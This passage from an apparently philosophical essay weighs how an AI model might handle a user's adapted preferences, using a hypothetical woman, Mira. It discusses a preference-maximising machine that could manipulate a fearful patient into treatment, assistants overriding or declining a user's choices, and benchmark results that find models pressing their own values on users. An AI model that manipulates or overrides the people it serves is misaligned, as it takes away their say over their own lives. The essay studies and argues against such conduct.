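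It also isn't clear which number belongs in the calculation. By her present wants, the course is worth −2.2 in both cases. Suppose, though, that she would value it at +3 if she had grown up among people who took courses. Once the assistant has ruled out the fee, it could use those imagined wants for the case in which she has adapted:

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2.2 = +0.4

Enrolling Mira looks like a good idea if the system uses the +3, and a bad one if it uses her present wants. Facts about the course can't settle which to use. The +3 is a guess about a hypothetical Mira with different wants, but the present Mira would have to sit through the classes.

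### Respect for her choices and for her judgement

A designer who trusted the +0.4 might treat it as permission to enroll Mira against her will. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, gives a reason not to, based on two kinds of respect. *Primary recognition respect* means letting people live by their own convictions, and *secondary recognition respect* means treating them as authorities on their own good. Enrolling Mira against her will violates the first. An assistant that let her refuse but recorded every refusal as a symptom would violate only the second.

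Nussbaum's approach gives people the first kind, because governments must offer the central capabilities without forcing anyone to use them. Terlazzo argues that it doesn't give them the second. Nussbaum says that a person has a capability only if she is inwardly ready to use it. Terlazzo's example is someone whose upbringing taught him to think only of himself. He lives among other people but isn't really able to care for them, because he sees no value in it. Many of the central capabilities seem to work this way, so having them requires valuing them. A woman who grew up without schooling and thinks it worthless can then never count as having freely rejected it, and she can get rid of her adaptive preference only by changing her mind. If the definition of an adaptive preference includes deprivation, a woman from a comfortable home who holds the same opinion doesn't have one, so her opinion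 is accepted.

Terlazzo would instead suspect a preference when the person would be very unlikely to want it after careful thought in better circumstances. If the person has thought it over in such circumstances and kept the preference, the suspicion should end. Outsiders could still use a list like Nussbaum's to notice what stops people from working out what they want, without declaring anyone's settled view wrong.

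Terlazzo argues that individuals may think each other mistaken about how to live, but a state that does so creates two classes of citizen, those it can trust about their own good and those it can't. An assistant that talks to hundreds of millions of people is in some ways closer to a state than to an opinionated friend. But it can't tax or arrest Mira, and telling her once that she may be underrating herself seems compatible with taking her seriously. Terlazzo considers the objection that thinking someone wrong on one point doesn't mean thinking her wrong on every point, and answers that the one point may be central to her life. That answer is good for religion or family but less convincing for an evening class, unless Mira's reason for refusing the class is one of her deepest convictions.

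Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses treatment because she is afraid of the pain. She knows she needs the treatment, and Wright stipulates that it would be good for her overall. Wright thinks a preference-based theory can only call her refusal a mistake that better information would correct. A Kantian can say that she knows what she ought to do and is giving in to fear, which seems to be what is happening.

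Wright worries that if a patient refused treatment out of fear, a machine built on Russell's principles would decide that she really wants it and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be forced or manipulated, the machine would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would assume that she wants her own happiness and needs the treatment to get it, but not that she had already chosen the treatment. It would first respect her refusal, then help her with her fear.

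Russell has replies to some of this. His theory allows for lapses as well as false beliefs, as the losing chess player shows, and it counts people's objections to manipulation among their preferences. In most cases both machines would do the same thing and help the patient with her fear. They differ when the benefit is large. If the treatment is worth 10 units to her and being tricked into it would cause her a loss of 4, a machine that maximises her preferences gains 6 by tricking her. The Kantian machine would not trick her even if the treatment were worth 100. Many people would also object to the trick, which suggests that they regard her say over her own body as a limit on what others may do for her, however much she would gain.

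Wright's rule has its own difficulty, since it requires knowing what the patient has willed. If she consented calmly on Monday and panics on Tuesday, she has expressed her will in two conflicting ways. A real system would also have to estimate whether the treatment is good for her, rather than having this stipulated, and its estimate could be wrong.

### Adapted choices, beliefs, desires and values

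Hardship can change what a person chooses, believes, desires or values, and each kind of change calls for a different response. This is a reason to consider them separately, rather than as a single preference, as in both arguments above.

| What has adapted | How it might look in Mira | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She wants the course, but nobody else can sit with her mother in the evenings | A daytime class, or paid care |
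| Belief | She thinks that people from her district always fail | The real pass rate, or meeting someone who passed |
| Desire | She knows she could pass and feels no pull towards it | Trying a class, or spending time with people who enjoy one |
| Values | She thinks it wrong for someone like her to push herself forward | A discussion in which either side might change its mind |

A person's adapted choice needs no correction because, as Khader argues, her circumstances should change instead. An adapted belief is the easiest to deal with openly, since she and the assistant can check it together, although it may turn out to be true. Facts do little to change an adapted desire. Terlazzo's second kind of respect matters most for values, because a person wants others to take her considered convictions seriously, and calling them a by-product of poverty fails to do that.

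The experiments fit this division loosely. The Saudi figures corrected a belief, the women council leaders seem to have affected desires, and the Indian lessons aimed to change values.

In practice the four overlap. A woman who believes for ten years that she would fail may end up not wanting to try, and the assistant can't tell from her choices which came first. But it doesn't need a full diagnosis to begin. If it finds a daytime class and she takes it, the obstacle was the evening schedule. If she turns that down too, it can mention the pass rate. It learns something from each step, and the early steps require it to assume very little about her.

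### Five possible responses

*Informing* her comes first in most cases, for the reasons in the calculation. But someone has to choose which facts to give her, which is also a weakness of the aids Russell prefers to nudges.

*Widening her options* works on adapted choices, and sometimes on more than the choices themselves. The India Forum (2024) describes a study by Ho and colleagues in West Bengal, which found that women were most receptive to jobs they could do from home while looking after their children. Interruptions made their work worse, but such jobs also led women towards less flexible ones later, and attitudes to women's employment improved. Nobody had to persuade these women that their original preference was defective. Women risk being trapped in flexible, badly paid work, so they should hear about other options after the first easy one. For Mira, an assistant could look for an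 online class or a single trial session, or hold a place that she can cancel without charge. Holding a place is fair only if it doesn't keep out someone who wants it.

*Asking again later* suits desires that may shift as life changes, but it can turn into nagging. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that Mira comes to value the course at +0.8, and that each unwanted reminder causes her 0.02 units of annoyance. A yearly reminder has an expected gain of 0.04, which outweighs the annoyance, but a monthly one gains only about 0.003. A better rule would have the assistant ask when her shifts change or a college opens nearby, and stop if she tells it to.

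*Refusing to help* leaves Mira free to act on the preference herself. If she asks the assistant to block all training offers permanently, it could decline and leave the setting to her, but warning her once and then doing it seems better. Refusal makes more sense when acting on the preference would harm someone else. If her employer asks the assistant to hide the offers from her, it should refuse. If she has other tools, she can work around a refusal, but if the assistant is her only way to reach the college, refusing amounts to overriding her.

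*Overriding* her preference needs much more justification. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill's example combines a false belief, a grave and immediate danger, near certainty about what the man wants, and an interference that lasts a few seconds. Mira's case has at most the false belief. The assistant has weeks to mention the fee, and a missed course will usually be offered again. Prior consent can replace some of Mill's conditions, as when she asks the assistant to hold her to a deadline. A suspicion that her hopes have adapted can't replace any of the conditions, but it is a reason to widen her options and ask again, which is sensible even if the suspicion is wrong.

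### What developers tell their assistants to do

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve. The constitution also includes a rough check for manipulation that resembles Colburn's test for covert influence. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

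The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gave similar guidance. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should point this out briefly and respectfully, then accept her decision. It should not steer her by manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

Under either document, Mira's assistant would tell her that the course is free, perhaps mention that it fits something she once said she wanted, and accept her answer. Neither document gives it grounds to enrol her. Anthropic's rules also partly cover her employer. A business that deploys Claude may restrict what it helps with, but may not turn it against the people using it. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

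Both documents mix several of the five views and leave much to the model's judgement. One standard they use is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. This works well for the programmer. It works less well if Mira has handed every decision about her future to the assistant and, when asked, calmly says this is fine because nothing much will come of her future anyway.

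Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. The test was undemanding because the judges were the developers' own models, which might miss the same problems as the models they were grading.

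*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, comes closer to Mira's situation. It scores assistants on six habits, including correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the best total score but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an assistant can be good at handing decisions back to people and still press its own values on them. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies. Both studies came out before Anthropic's 2026 constitution, and neither followed real users long enough to find out whether they were later glad of the help.
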